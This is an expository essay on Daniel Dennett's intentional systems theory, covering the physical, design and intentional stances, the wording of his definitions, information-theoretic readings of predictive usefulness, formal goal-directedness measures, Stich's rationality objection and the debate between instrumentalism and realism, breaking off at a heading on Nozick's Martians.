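# Dennett's intentional systems theory: is predictability enough for belief and desire?

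## What is an intentional system?

Intentional systems theory is an account of belief and desire by the American philosopher Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), who first set it out in 1971 and defended it for decades. People routinely predict one another by working out what a person believes and wants, and then asking what it would be sensible to do given those beliefs and desires. This method also works on many other things, including mice and chess programs. Dennett calls anything it predicts well enough an *intentional system*. He also makes a much stronger claim, that being an intentional system is all there is to having beliefs and desires. One can accept the definition without accepting this claim.

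### Aboutness

Philosophers use *intentionality* to mean what Dennett and Haugeland (1987) call "aboutness" in *Intentionality*, a short article for a reference work. This is wider than the ordinary sense, in which people do something intentionally when they mean to do it. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but neither icebergs nor Paris are about anything. The object need not exist. Children have beliefs about Santa Claus, and a person can want a two-ton diamond whether or not one exists.

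The term "intentional" is medieval and comes from a Latin verb for aiming, as an archer aims an arrow. The philosopher and psychologist Franz Brentano revived the idea in 1874, holding that every mental phenomenon is directed at, or about, some object and that no physical phenomenon is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* entry, that thesis shaped much of twentieth-century philosophy of mind. It is awkward for anyone who thinks, as Dennett does, that minds are physical, because if nothing physical can be about anything, neither brains nor computers can be. Dennett approaches the problem indirectly, by asking when it is useful to treat a physical thing as if it had states that are about the world.

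Intending to do something is only one of the many states that have intentionality. When police ask whether a driver hit a bridge intentionally, they are using the word in its everyday sense. Nobody recognises a horse on purpose, but the recognition is intentional in the philosophical sense because it is about a horse. It would have been a different state if the onlooker had taken the animal for a moose. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, wrote the philosophical word with a capital I to distinguish the two senses.

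A belief also picks out its object in a particular way, and this matters for prediction. If Jones is the Mad Strangler, then a woman who sits next to Jones sits next to the Mad Strangler, whether or not she knows it. But she can believe that Jones is harmless without believing that the Mad Strangler is, and what she does next depends on which of these she believes. Similarly, Brutus stabs the man on his left because he takes him to be Caesar, and would have left him alone if he had mistaken him for Cassius. Dennett put the word "intentional" in the name because of this dependence on how a belief presents its object.

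### The physical, design and intentional stances

Dennett introduces his way of predicting things by contrasting it with two more familiar ones. He calls all three *stances*, and in his 1996 book *Kinds of Minds* he applies each to an alarm clock.

A person who takes the *physical stance* predicts a thing's behavior from its physical make-up and the laws of physics. If someone lets go of the clock, it will fall, just as a stone or a goldfish would. This prediction assumes only that the laws hold and that the account of the clock's physical state is correct. The physical stance is therefore the safest way to predict anything, but it is also the most laborious for anything complicated.

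A person who takes the *design stance* ignores the physical details and assumes that the thing works as its design requires. Suppose the clock is digital and its new owner has never seen that make before. She can tell from the buttons how to set the alarm, and she will rely on it to wake her for a train without knowing whether the clock runs on a battery or on sunlight. But she is making two extra assumptions, that the clock has the design she supposes and that it will not malfunction, and either could be false. If someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, an example Dennett (1981) mentions in passing in *True Believers*, she will have to go back to physics to predict what it will do. The design stance also works for living things. Farmers depended on predicting what seeds would do when planted long before anyone understood the chemistry.

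The *intentional stance* treats a thing as a rational agent that acts on beliefs and desires. Seen this way, an alarm clock is a servant who promises to wake its master, notices that the hour has come and keeps the promise. Dennett concedes that nobody needs this story to understand an alarm clock, though a parent might well explain one to a child that way. The stance becomes useful with more complicated machines, and his favourite example is the chess-playing computer.

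Someone with unlimited patience could predict a chess computer's next move from the physical stance, by tracing the input energies through the machine until it printed the move. Dennett calls this a "pointless and herculean labor", but grants that it would work in principle. From the design stance, one would follow the program's instructions step by step, and the prediction would be right as long as nothing broke. Dennett judged in 1971 that the best programs were already too complex for even the people who wrote them to predict this way. A human opponent therefore has to use the intentional stance. She asks what the best move would be for a player that wants to win, knows the rules and has information about the board, and she expects the computer to make it.

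The opponent's prediction depends on everything a design-stance prediction depends on, and also on the design being good. Calling the machine "rational" here means only that its design is optimal for its goals, within the rules of chess and given the information it has. Her prediction can therefore fail in more ways. The computer may break down, or a weakness in the program may lead it to play a poor move. She may also misjudge the machine's goals or information, or be too weak a player to find the best move herself. Dennett called such predictions "very precarious" and credited the programmers for the fact that these predictions came true often enough to be worth making.

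One person can take all three stances towards the same computer without contradicting herself. She can treat it as an agent when she plays against it, as a design when she rewrites its program and as a physical object when she repairs it. Moving from the physical stance to the design stance, and from there to the intentional stance, makes prediction faster but less reliable. She can foresee a breakdown only from the physical stance, unless the computer's makers built the breakdown in. The intentional stance lets her predict what the computer will do if it plays well, but not that a loose wire will make it fail.

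### The wording of the definition

Dennett defined "intentional system" several times, and the definitions have different requirements. Dennett (2007) kept one of the two adverbs from his 1981 definition and replaced the other in *Intentional Systems Theory*, his summary of the theory for the *Oxford Handbook of Philosophy of Mind*.

| Year | Wording | What it asks of a thing |
|---|---|---|
| 1971 | ascribing beliefs and desires "at least sometimes" explains and predicts its behaviour | some successes |
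| 1981 | "reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy" | a great many predictions, most of them correct |
| 2007 | "usefully and voluminously" predictable from the intentional stance | a great many predictions that are worth having |

Taken literally, the 1971 definition would count something as an intentional system after only a handful of successful predictions. In the same paper, Dennett also says that a thing is an intentional system only relative to someone who has a strategy for predicting what it will do. This makes it sound as though the chess computer could gain or lose the status depending on who is observing it.

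The two adverbs in the 1981 version make the definition stricter, and Dennett also takes back much of the relativity. He says that people are free to adopt the intentional stance or not, but that the facts about whether it would succeed are "perfectly objective". A chess computer is therefore an intentional system even if only repairmen deal with it, because the stance would work if somebody tried it.

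A plausible reason for Dennett's change from "reliably" to "usefully" is that a prediction can be reliable but worthless. One can reliably predict that a lectern will stay where it is by assuming that it wants to be there, and in 1981 Dennett had to argue separately that this does not make the lectern an intentional system. The word "usefully" excludes the lectern by definition. But a prediction is useful *to* somebody, and a being that could calculate everything from physics would have no use for the intentional stance. The change therefore revives the worry, which the 1981 version had tried to rule out, that believers exist only from the point of view of observers with limited powers.

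The definition did not tighten steadily. In between, *Precis of the intentional stance* (Dennett, 1988) counts any system that the stance predicts and explains as an intentional system, "whatever its innards". *Kinds of Minds* defines intentional systems as all and only the things that are predictable or explicable from the intentional stance, with no adverbs, and its list runs from self-replicating molecules and thermostats through amoebas and plants to people. None of the wordings sets a numerical threshold, and the adverbs mark a matter of degree, so they do not draw a sharp line between intentional systems and everything else.

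"Voluminously" refers to the number of successful predictions that come from treating a thing as an agent, not to how much the thing does or how complicated its behavior is. A thunderstorm does a great deal, but that does not make it an intentional system. Nor is being predictable enough. Few things are more predictable than Mars, whose position astronomers can work out many years ahead, but they do so from the physical stance, using its mass, its motion and the law of gravitation. Adding that Mars desires to keep to its orbit and believes that it is on course would not help them predict its position.

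According to *Dennett and the Intentional Stance*, a thing is an intentional system only if the intentional stance is *required* to predict it reliably and voluminously. A lectern fails this test because the physical stance predicts it just as well. The condition rules out lecterns and planets, but it seems too strong as a general rule. Engineers can understand a thermostat perfectly well without crediting it with beliefs, yet Dennett still counts thermostats as intentional systems, if very poor ones. A weaker condition fits his examples better, namely that the stance must yield predictions the predictor did not already have when she chose which beliefs and desires to ascribe.

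Even then there are awkward cases. In *Kinds of Minds* Dennett says that the physical stance is the only one available for things that are neither alive nor artefacts, which would exclude planets. Yet in 1981 he had reported that an electrician who was protecting his water pump from lightning explained that lightning wants to find the best way to ground and can be tricked into taking another path. This was a useful prediction, and it came from the intentional stance. If lightning is still not an intentional system, the most likely reason is that the stance yields only one or two predictions of this kind, whereas an intentional system must be "voluminously" predictable.

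### The definition and the claim about belief

This definition alone implies nothing about minds. Dennett can name a class of things as he likes, and he uses a made-up example to show how little a name commits anyone to. Suppose that astrology worked on some people, so that one could predict their lives from the date and hour of their birth. We could call them "astrological systems". As far as anyone knows there are none, but the definition is still coherent. If we did find some, the name would not explain why the predictions came true.

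In 1971 Dennett defined an intentional system as one whose behaviour can be explained and predicted by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. He did not claim in this definition that such systems really have beliefs and desires, so he called doubts about whether the chess computer really has beliefs "misplaced". Someone who prefers to call them "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots" will do the same calculation and expect the same move.

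Ten years later, Dennett had gone further and held that any system whose behaviour the intentional strategy predicts well is "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". He extends this to particular beliefs. To believe that there is milk in the fridge is to be an intentional system whose most predictive interpretation includes that belief. The general view that having a belief consists in being best interpreted as having it is called *interpretationism*. Dennett accepted the word with some reluctance, because he also wanted to say that belief is an objective matter.

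Two statements are therefore in play:

- **The stipulation:** a thing is an intentional system if it is usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance.
- **The sufficiency claim:** if a thing is an intentional system, then it really has beliefs and desires.

The stipulation is true by definition, so no discovery could refute it. The sufficiency claim would be false if even one thing were predictable in the required way but believed nothing. Dennett asserts something stronger than sufficiency, since "all there is to being a true believer" also rules out believers who are *not* intentional systems. He acknowledged in 1981 that his arguments had won few converts and had attracted many supposed counterexamples.

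Dennett rejects the natural division of intentional systems into those that really have beliefs and those that we merely find it handy to treat as if they did. He thinks that this sorting would either go on for ever or end in an arbitrary ruling, so he starts from the fact that the strategy works, at least a little, across the whole range. His amoeba example shows both the attraction of this approach and its difficulty. The amoeba moves towards the nutrient-rich end of a laboratory dish and away from the toxic end. In *Kinds of Minds* Dennett says that we need not decide whether it is seeking food or only "seeking" it, because it is a predictable intentional system in either case. He is right about the label, but someone who also holds the sufficiency claim cannot leave the question open. If the amoeba is predictable enough to count, then it has desires and is seeking food in the ordinary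 sense, without the quotation marks.

### Borrowed meaning and absent feeling

When Dennett first described the chess computer, he listed several things that make no difference to whether it is an intentional system, including its origin and whether it is conscious. Excluding each one raises a doubt about the sufficiency claim.

The doubt about origin concerns where meaning comes from. A shopping list is about milk only because someone wrote it as a reminder to buy milk. Meaning that a thing has only because someone uses or designs it to mean something is *derived intentionality*. *Original intentionality*, which some authors call "intrinsic", is meaning that a thing does not get from any other user or designer. Philosophers who follow John Searle in drawing this distinction hold that human thoughts have the original kind and that artefacts have only the derived kind. A chess computer exists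 because people wanted something to play against. If its goal of winning likewise comes only from them, it may have no desires of its own, however predictable it is.

The other doubt is about feeling. A chess program will defend its queen tenaciously, and its opponent does well to expect this. But, as Dennett himself asks, what does a computer care whether it wins or loses? People who want something badly usually feel that they want it, and they feel their striving and disappointment too. Philosophers call such felt experience *phenomenal consciousness*. Someone who thinks that real desire requires it will see only goal-directed behaviour in the chess program, although the opponent's prediction of the next move is the same on either view.

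## How does the intentional stance produce predictions, and how many are enough?

In 1981, Dennett set out the steps a person follows, usually without noticing, when she expects a chess computer to defend its queen. She decides to treat the machine as a rational agent. She works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then what it ought to want. Finally, she predicts that it will do what an agent with those beliefs and desires would do to get what it wants. She never looks inside the machine, and she attributes beliefs and desires to it entirely by judging what would be sensible for such a thing to believe and want.

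### Choosing the beliefs and desires

The working rule for beliefs is to attribute to a system every truth that is relevant to its interests and that its experience so far has made available. People normally come to know about whatever they are exposed to, so hardly anyone will believe a man who watched someone load a gun and then says he didn't know it was loaded. The rule is limited to truths relevant to the system's interests because nobody takes in everything. Anyone in a room could easily work out the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers, but almost nobody has a belief about it.

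Dennett's 1971 example of a mouse shows the whole procedure. The mouse can see a cat waiting at one mousehole and cheese at another. Both facts are in view and matter to a mouse, so the predictor credits it with both beliefs. She adds a desire to eat and a desire to avoid danger, and predicts that it will head for the cheese. She doesn't need to know about maze experiments or this mouse's training, but she does need to assume that the mouse can put its beliefs together. If it could believe that there is a cat on the left, and that it had better not go left if there is a cat there, and still go left, she could not predict anything from its beliefs.

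The rule for beliefs attributes slightly too much, because people forget things, and it leaves out false beliefs altogether. To account for these, Dennett says that every false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. A man in a bar who falsely believes there is a snake on the next stool also believes, truly, that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away, and that he seems to see a snake on it. If he believes something false because Jones told him, he is still right that Jones said it and that Jones is usually clever and honest. Dennett guesses that less than a tenth of anyone's beliefs fall outside the basic rule, though he doubts that anybody could count them. Even if Democritus's physics was entirely false, he knew which house he lived in and what to look for in a pair of sandals.

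These histories limit which beliefs the predictor can attribute. She has to explain how the system came to have a belief, and the explanation has to fit everything else she has attributed to the system. Otherwise, she could rescue any failed prediction by inventing a false belief that would have produced the behaviour.

The predictor attributes desires in the same way, starting with those that any person ought to have, such as survival, food, comfort, procreation and freedom from pain. She then adds desires for whatever the person believes to be the best means to these. She needs a history to explain a bizarre or harmful desire, just as she does for a false belief. Speech complicates this, because people can announce desires that nobody could have guessed, such as one for a two-egg mushroom omelette and a half bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy. Putting a desire into words can also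 make it more exact. Dennett imagines a customer who orders baked beans, and the waiter asks, "How many?" Once the customer names a number, he has a reason to want that number, although he had no such preference before.

Beliefs and desires produce actions together, so no single act reveals either. To infer from a man standing under a tree that he believes it is raining, we have to assume that he wants to stay dry, and to infer the desire we have to assume the belief. Dennett accepts this circularity. In the 1971 paper he imagines landing on a planet whose inhabitants look nothing like us, and says that visitors could still begin to work out the inhabitants' beliefs and desires by observing what helps or harms them and what regularities their behaviour shows, and by assuming that natural selection had made them respond sensibly to their surroundings.

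In the final step, the predictor assumes the system is perfectly rational and weakens that assumption when the facts require it. Strictly, a perfectly rational system would believe all of the infinitely many things that follow from its beliefs. The predictor only needs to assume that it reaches the conclusions relevant to its present situation. Even then, the predictor sometimes can't narrow the prediction to one act.

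### What a prediction is worth

In chess, a prediction from the intentional stance can be informative even when it doesn't single out one move. Dennett observes that a typical position allows very many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen have anything to be said for them. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 35 legal moves and the intentional stance narrows them to 5 serious candidates. We can measure the gain in *bits*, where one bit is the information needed to halve a set of equally likely options. Narrowing 35 options to 5 gains log₂(35/5) bits, or about 2.8. If the machine makes 40 such moves in a game, the total is about 112 bits.

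That figure assumes that the machine always plays one of the 5 candidates. Suppose instead that it does so nine times in ten, and that the predictor allows for this by spreading a tenth of her confidence over the other 30 moves. Her average saving is then

0.9 × log₂(35 × 0.9/5) + 0.1 × log₂(35 × 0.1/30) ≈ 2.1 bits a move,

or about 83 bits over the game. The mistakes cost her roughly a quarter of the benefit. Fallible predictions can therefore be well worth having, which is why Dennett can admit that the stance is risky and still recommend it.

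For the lectern, by contrast, the intentional stance has no predictive value. Dennett supposes that the lectern believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The prediction that it will stay put is always correct, but, as Dennett points out, everyone already knew that it would and chose the beliefs and desires to fit. The stance reduces one expected outcome to one expected outcome, and log₂(1/1) is zero. Repeating the prediction every minute for a year would give about half a million correct predictions, but the total would still be zero.

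These two cases suggest fairly exact meanings for the two adverbs in the definition. A system is *usefully* predictable if predictions about it rule out possibilities that the predictor could not already rule out, and *voluminously* predictable if they keep doing so across a wide range of situations. Dennett does not put this in terms of bits of information, but this reading fits his treatment of the lectern.

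The reading also explains why vague predictions can count. Nobody can use the intentional stance to predict the exact words of a politician's speech, but one may be confident that he will side with the unions against his own party. In another of Dennett's examples, the American secretary of state announces that he is a paid KGB agent. Nothing like this has ever happened, yet anyone can predict that the president will consult the cabinet and dismiss him, that reporters will cover the story, and that readers will write letters about the coverage. These predictions leave the physical details open, which makes it possible to chain them together.

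However, the number of bits the intentional stance saves depends on what the predictor already knows, as well as on the system. The chess figures measure the saving relative to someone who knows only the rules. A programmer who could run the machine's code ahead of the game would already know every move, so the stance would save him nothing. It would also save nothing for Martian physicists who calculate human behaviour particle by particle, whom Robert Nozick imagined as an objection to Dennett.

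### From lightning to people

Dennett applies the stance to very different things, and how much it helps with prediction varies enormously. It helps little with lightning, where it predicts only the path to ground. Growers in places with late spring storms do well to plant apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, but describing the trees this way helps predict when they will blossom and little else. A clam that believes danger is near will keep its shell shut until it is convinced that the danger has passed. This gives the predictor only one act to forecast, though that act helps the clam survive.

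Dennett is willing, "going along with the gag", to allow a thermostat about half a dozen beliefs and fewer desires. It can believe that the room is too cold or that the boiler is off. These beliefs and desires lead to only two acts, switching the boiler on and switching it off. The intentional stance yields many more predictions about people. Dennett was ready to bet in 1971 that if he asked a thousand American mathematicians what seven times five is, more than nine hundred would say thirty-five. He made this prediction without knowing anything about their brains, by assuming that they could get the answer right and would want to. The same assumption yields predictions about what they will do at the shops, in an argument or in a fire.

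Counting correct predictions seems to overstate the case for attributing beliefs to a thermostat. A thermostat that switches a boiler thousands of times a year yields thousands of correct predictions, each better than a guess between "on" and "off". But one simple rule, that the switch closes below 65 degrees, yields the same predictions without mentioning beliefs. If the predictor already has that rule, the intentional stance adds nothing. A fair test should therefore compare the stance with the best simple mechanical description of the thing, rather than with blind guessing, which is too easy to beat.

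### Enriching the thermostat

Dennett uses the thermostat to answer a different complaint, that its supposed beliefs are hardly about anything. A thermostat has no concept of heat or of a boiler. If an engineer disconnected it from the boiler and wired the same mechanism to a water tank or a train, it would regulate the water level or the speed just as well. Dennett therefore argues that the mechanism itself supports attributing only a belief that some A is too F or too G, and that doing K will make it more F. The letters could stand for rooms, temperatures and boilers, or for tanks, levels and valves.

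He then adds to the device one piece at a time. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, an ear so that people can tell it they are cold, and enough geography to conclude that it is probably somewhere cold if it learns it is in Winnipeg in December. It can also choose a fuel, buy it from the cheapest reliable dealer and check the weather stripping. Each internal state now has several causes and several effects, and states combine to produce further states.

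Every addition makes the device harder to use for anything else. An engineer could easily adapt the original mechanism to control a train's speed, but a device that responds to shivering people, reads the calendar and orders heating oil would make no sense as a speed regulator. In terms Dennett borrows from logic, fewer *models*, or ways of assigning things in the world to the letters, make sense of the device's internal states. Following the computer scientist John McCarthy, he compares this to breaking a cipher. Two unrelated readings may both fit a short coded message, but they are less likely to both fit a longer one. Eventually only one interpretation is workable in practice, though Dennett denies that the others ever become impossible in principle.

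This matters for the sufficiency claim because the additions that pin down what the device's states are about also make it more voluminously predictable. With more sensors, it responds to more kinds of situation, and with more options, each prediction excludes more alternatives. Dennett concludes that his apparently shallow test severely constrains the internal organisation of a genuine believer. His argument is persuasive for devices built like his thermostat, but it does not rule out a machine that looks up each response in an enormous stored table, which would be just as predictable with almost no internal organisation.

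### Is there a threshold?

Dennett says there is "no magic moment" between the simple thermostat and a system that really represents the world. Better thermostats have somewhat more demanding representations, household robots have more demanding ones still, and the series eventually reaches people. Any cutoff for belief would separate two devices that differ by one sensor or one extra option, and he sees no reason to think belief begins there.

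The argument supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. If small steps connect two cases, the boundary between them may be vague, but this does not show that both cases have the property to some degree. Small steps also connect a man with a full head of hair to a man with none, but the second man is not hairy to any degree. The series is therefore compatible with people having beliefs, some robots being borderline cases and thermostats having no beliefs.

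Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who counted himself in Dennett's camp, takes this position in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993). Under his *unity condition*, we may describe a thing in terms of beliefs and desires only when doing so brings together behaviour that has nothing else in common. He imagines a sea animal that waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it picks up a trace of a certain chemical. One kind of stimulus produces one kind of movement, so there is nothing for a belief about food to explain. A different animal might find food by many routes, in response to sights, smells and sounds that share no physical feature. Its situations are alike in that it can do something in each to get food, and its movements are alike only in that they tend to get it.

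The account has to allow for mistakes, since an animal may stalk something that only looks like food. Bennett therefore includes situations that are relevantly similar, given the animal's senses, to ones in which it could get food. The animal must move in a way that would probably have succeeded if the situation had been what it resembled.

An ordinary thermostat fails the unity condition because it has one kind of input and one kind of output. The enriched thermostat plausibly passes, since shivering people, a spoken complaint and a date in December have little in common except that they indicate a cold room. Bennett accepts that the condition comes in degrees, but he points out that a thing can still "fall right off the bottom end of the scale". This fits common sense about thermostats, and Dennett could accept it with little change to his theory.

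### Measuring goal-directedness

Some computer scientists have tried to replace judgements of this kind with a calculation. Laurent Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, start explicitly from Dennett's stances. They compare two ways of describing the same record of behaviour. A *device* hypothesis gives a rule that takes the system directly from inputs to outputs. An *agent* hypothesis gives a goal and predicts whatever would serve it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then gives the probability that the system is an agent:

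P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) ÷ [P(behaviour | agent) × P(agent) + P(behaviour | device) × P(device)]

P(behaviour | agent) is an average over many possible goals, and P(behaviour | device) is one over many possible rules, with simpler hypotheses given more weight in both. Orseau and colleagues tried the method on the paths of an object moving around a small grid.

To see how the formula works, suppose an object takes a winding path round several walls to reach a corner. The agent hypotheses, averaged over the possible goals, give that path a probability of 1 in 8, and the device hypotheses, averaged over the possible rules, give it 1 in 1,000. If the two descriptions started out equally likely, the probability that the object is an agent is 0.125/(0.125 + 0.001), or about 99 per cent. The agent description has no such advantage for a lectern, because "It never moves"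 is a very short rule that predicts the lectern perfectly, and a story about its wish to stay can do no better. Similarly, a one-line rule predicts the thermostat's behaviour at least as well as the half dozen beliefs attributed to it.

But the verdict can change as the record grows. Suppose that the full program of a chess computer takes 100,000 bits to write down, beyond what it takes to state the aim and rules of chess, and that the agent description always leaves 5 equally likely moves. Someone who has the program can pick out the actual move, which saves a further log₂5 or 2.3 bits each time. After about 43,000 moves, or a little over a thousand games, these savings exceed the length of the program, and the device description is ahead. The computer has not changed, and it is hard to believe that it could lose its desires because somebody watched it for longer. The crossover might come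 later or never if the agent hypotheses could sharpen their predictions too, but in this form the test measures which description accounts for a given body of evidence in fewer bits.

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure something slightly different, namely how well the hypothesis that a system is pursuing a particular goal predicts what it does. They call the result *maximum entropy goal-directedness*. For a system that makes a series of choices, one can write it as

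MEG = max over β of E[ Σ ( log π_β(action | situation) − log(1/n) ) ]

Here n is the number of available actions, so a blind guess gives each a probability of 1/n. The term π_β is the probability that an imperfect pursuer of the goal would take the action the system took, and β sets how strongly that pursuer favours better actions over worse ones. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β rises it comes closer to always choosing the best action. The formula uses whichever β predicts the system best, adds up the advantage over guessing at each choice, and takes the average (E) over the ways things could go.

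Suppose a mouse chooses between two tunnels, one of which contains cheese. If it always picks the tunnel with cheese, the score is one bit per choice, the maximum for two options. If it picks that tunnel nine times in ten, the best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse does too, and the score is 0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53 bits. If it picks each tunnel half the time, the score is zero. The score is also zero if the choice of tunnel doesn't affect the goal, because the model then gives both tunnels equal probability at every value of β.

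The comparison here is with guessing, so a thermostat can score well. The lectern is also a problem again, because someone has to specify a system's options before the calculation can begin. If a careless modeller gives the lectern a choice each minute between staying and leaving, and a goal of staying, it scores a full bit every minute. The sensible answer is that a lectern has no such choice, but the modeller has to make that judgement before measuring anything.

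A 2025 successor, *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* by Tom Everitt and colleagues, changes the standard of comparison to what a model's own abilities would allow. It estimates those abilities from smaller subtasks, then measures how fully the model uses them when given the whole task as a goal. Most of the models tested fell short. The comparison distinguishes limited ability from a failure to use ability fully, but it assumes that the system has the goal.

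These measures capture the goal-directed part of the intentional stance well but reveal little about the rest, including beliefs. MacDermott and colleagues' formula assumes a pursuer that acts on how the world really works, so a system that pursues its goal sensibly under a false belief will look less goal-directed than it is. A goal written as a score over outcomes also doesn't show how the agent thinks of the goal's object, which is what distinguished believing that Jones is harmless from believing that the Mad Strangler is. Both earlier doubts about the sufficiency claim also remain, since a system can score highly even if its goal comes entirely from its designers or it feels nothing.

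### Are people rational enough?

In the last step, the predictor assumes that the system will act rationally. Stephen Stich objected in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (Stich 2011), an essay from the early 1980s, that people often fail to do so, and that Dennett's theory cannot describe them when they act irrationally. He gives the example of an astronaut who puts his craft into a spin. The astronaut may have miscalculated the control setting by hand, or forgotten to allow for an asteroid he could see through the window. Both are ordinary explanations that appeal to his beliefs. But an ideally rational agent would not miscalculate or forget anything relevant, so neither explanation could be true of one.

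Desires raise the same problem. Smith knows that chocolate will give him a week of painful hives, but he still wants the bar at the checkout. Brown gives up his holiday to look for a spider in the Nevada desert, although he dislikes heat and does not even find spiders pretty. It would be odd to say that Brown *ought* to want the spider, yet he does. Stich argues that if people have only the beliefs and desires they ought to have, we can no longer say many true and important things about them.

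Stich finds two replies in Dennett's writings and calls them the hard line and the soft line. The hard line keeps the ideal of rationality and plays down the exceptions. On this view, when a prediction fails, we first suppose that the person lacked some information or had different priorities. If neither explains the failure and he really is being irrational, then no coherent set of beliefs describes him, and we must fall back on the design stance, as an attendant might with a severely disturbed patient.

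Stich objects with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives a customer two cents too little change. The customer assumes that the boy is not yet good at sums, not that he is a cheat or thinks a quarter is worth 23 cents. Dennett can answer that "not good at sums" describes a flaw in how the boy works, and so belongs to the design stance. He says something similar about our expectation that a chess opponent will forget a knight, which he thinks a rigorous science would restate in terms of design. But the boy is still a believer while he counts. Even if the customer can't use the intentional stance to predict the mistake, he can use it to predict almost all of the rest of the exchange. The boy knows that he owes change and wants to give it, so the customer can expect him to hand over two more cents if someone points out the mistake.

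Stich's case of Oscar, a safety engineer, makes the ideal of perfect rationality look worse. Oscar fails to stop an operation that leads to an explosion. The data on his desk logically implied an equation that any competent engineer would have recognised as a danger sign, but nobody could have known that the data implied it until a mathematician proved a new theorem six months after the accident. A perfectly rational Oscar would have believed the equation, but no board of inquiry would be puzzled that the real Oscar didn't, or blame him for it.

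Defenders of the hard line can also appeal to evolution, arguing that natural selection would have removed creatures with mostly false beliefs. Stich replies that selection favours whatever helps an animal survive and reproduce, which need not be true beliefs. An animal that falls ill after one meal may do well to treat every similar food as poisonous, even if nearly all such foods are safe. If we defined rational thinking as whatever thinking selection favours, evolved creatures would be rational by definition. But a predictor would then have to study an animal's physiology and habitat to learn what was rational for it, and the intentional stance was supposed to make that unnecessary.

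If irrational belief makes no sense, then some results in psychology make no sense either. By the time Stich wrote, experimenters had collected many cases in which people reason badly in predictable ways, and had described them as cases of mistaken belief and faulty inference. Stich (1985) rejected philosophers' arguments that no experiment could show people to be irrational. He seems right, because a theory of belief should not settle in advance what such experiments can find.

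The soft line gives up the claim that believers are ideally rational and uses the ideal as a starting point. Stich quotes a version in which each system has its own set of inferences that it actually makes. Any real system makes fewer than the full set of valid inferences that a perfect reasoner would make, but it must make some, because a thing that drew no conclusions would not be an intentional system. Dennett had doubts about fixing such a set for people in general. He compared it to adding a rule to chess that a game still counts as legal if it has no more than some fixed number of illegal moves. In a later paper he more readily granted that people learn a great deal from experience about how others go wrong, provided this knowledge is "laid over" a framework of what it would be rational to think.

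The soft line succeeds as a way of predicting people. It handles the astronaut, the boy and the engineer, and it fits the chess illustration, in which a machine that strayed from the candidates one time in ten was still well worth predicting. It also doesn't weaken the sufficiency claim, because the definition requires many useful predictions but not perfect reasoning. But the corrections can only go so far. Dennett said in 1971 that as the exceptions mount up, the predictions become more cumbersome, until the predictor is really working from the design stance. She is also treating the person as Dennett treated the lectern if she adds each exception only after seeing the behaviour it explains.

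Stich thinks instead that we understand other people by comparing them with ourselves, which he says explains why we can easily interpret familiar mistakes but cannot say what someone believes when their mistakes are very strange. This is an attractive description of everyday practice, but it helps less with clams or the inhabitants of a distant planet, whose thinking may not resemble ours at all. Dennett's appeal to what a creature needs is more useful in these cases.

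It is also often unclear what a creature ought to believe. Stich asks whether a frog with an insect flying past on its right should believe that there is an insect there, only that there is food there, or merely that if it flicks its tongue in a certain way, something tasty will end up in its mouth. Dennett's rules do not obviously favour any of these beliefs, and all three ordinarily lead to the same prediction about the frog's tongue.

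## Does successful prediction show that the beliefs are real?

People predict one another well from the intentional stance even though nobody is perfectly rational, but a description can predict well without being true. Navigators still find their position at sea by treating the stars as points on a sphere that turns around the Earth, although there is no such sphere. *Instrumentalism* about a theory is the view that the theory is only a tool for prediction, so its success gives us no reason to believe in the things it mentions. On an instrumentalist view of the intentional stance, someone who expects a chess computer to protect its queen because it "wants to win" can forecast its moves well but has learned nothing about what the computer wants. If the same is true of people, then nobody really has beliefs and desires in the sense that the sufficiency claim requires.

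### From instrumentalism to mild realism

Dennett's early wording made it easy to read him as an instrumentalist. He noted that calling something an intentional system, as he defined the term in 1971, did not mean that it really had beliefs and desires. He also called the decision to use the intentional stance pragmatic, neither right nor wrong in itself.

By 1981 Dennett wanted to combine two views that philosophers usually treat as rivals. A realist thinks that whether someone has a certain belief is like whether she has a certain virus, an internal fact about which observers can make good guesses. An interpretationist thinks it is more like whether she has style or talent, where the answer depends partly on the questioner's interests. Dennett held that belief is objective, but that we can detect it only by adopting the intentional stance and confirm it only by the stance's success. He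 called this a "milder sort of realism". It differs from the stronger sort in cases such as self-deception. A strong realist holds that a self-deceived man has some definite set of beliefs, even if we cannot identify them by adopting the stance, whereas Dennett holds that there may be no fact about exactly which beliefs the man has, just as there may be no correct wiring diagram for a partly melted amplifier.

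In *Back from the Drawing Board*, Dennett (1993) regretted letting the philosopher Ned Block persuade him to accept the label "instrumentalist". Every sensible scientist is an instrumentalist about centres of gravity, but readers took him to hold the radical doctrine that electrons are no more real than the Equator. He also came to think that calling his view "mild realism" had been a tactical mistake.

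Dennett's favourite comparison for beliefs was the centre of gravity. A centre of gravity is a mathematical point that nobody could find by cutting an object open, yet an engineer who knows where it is can work out when a loaded lorry will tip. In *Real Patterns* (1991), Dennett quotes two critics who attacked the comparison from opposite sides. Peter Smith objected that such descriptions are useful simplifications but strictly false, since the Earth and the Moon are not really two point masses. Fred Dretske, in a 1988 commentary in *Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, responded that he was a realist about centres of gravity.

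Dennett answers with the example of "Dennett's lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he has ever lost. This point is as well defined as any centre of gravity, but no science has a use for it. He therefore sets aside whether abstract objects exist in general and asks which of them help us represent something real in the world. Beliefs would pass this test if ascribing them picks out a pattern that exists whether or not anyone ascribes them.

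### Nozick's Martians

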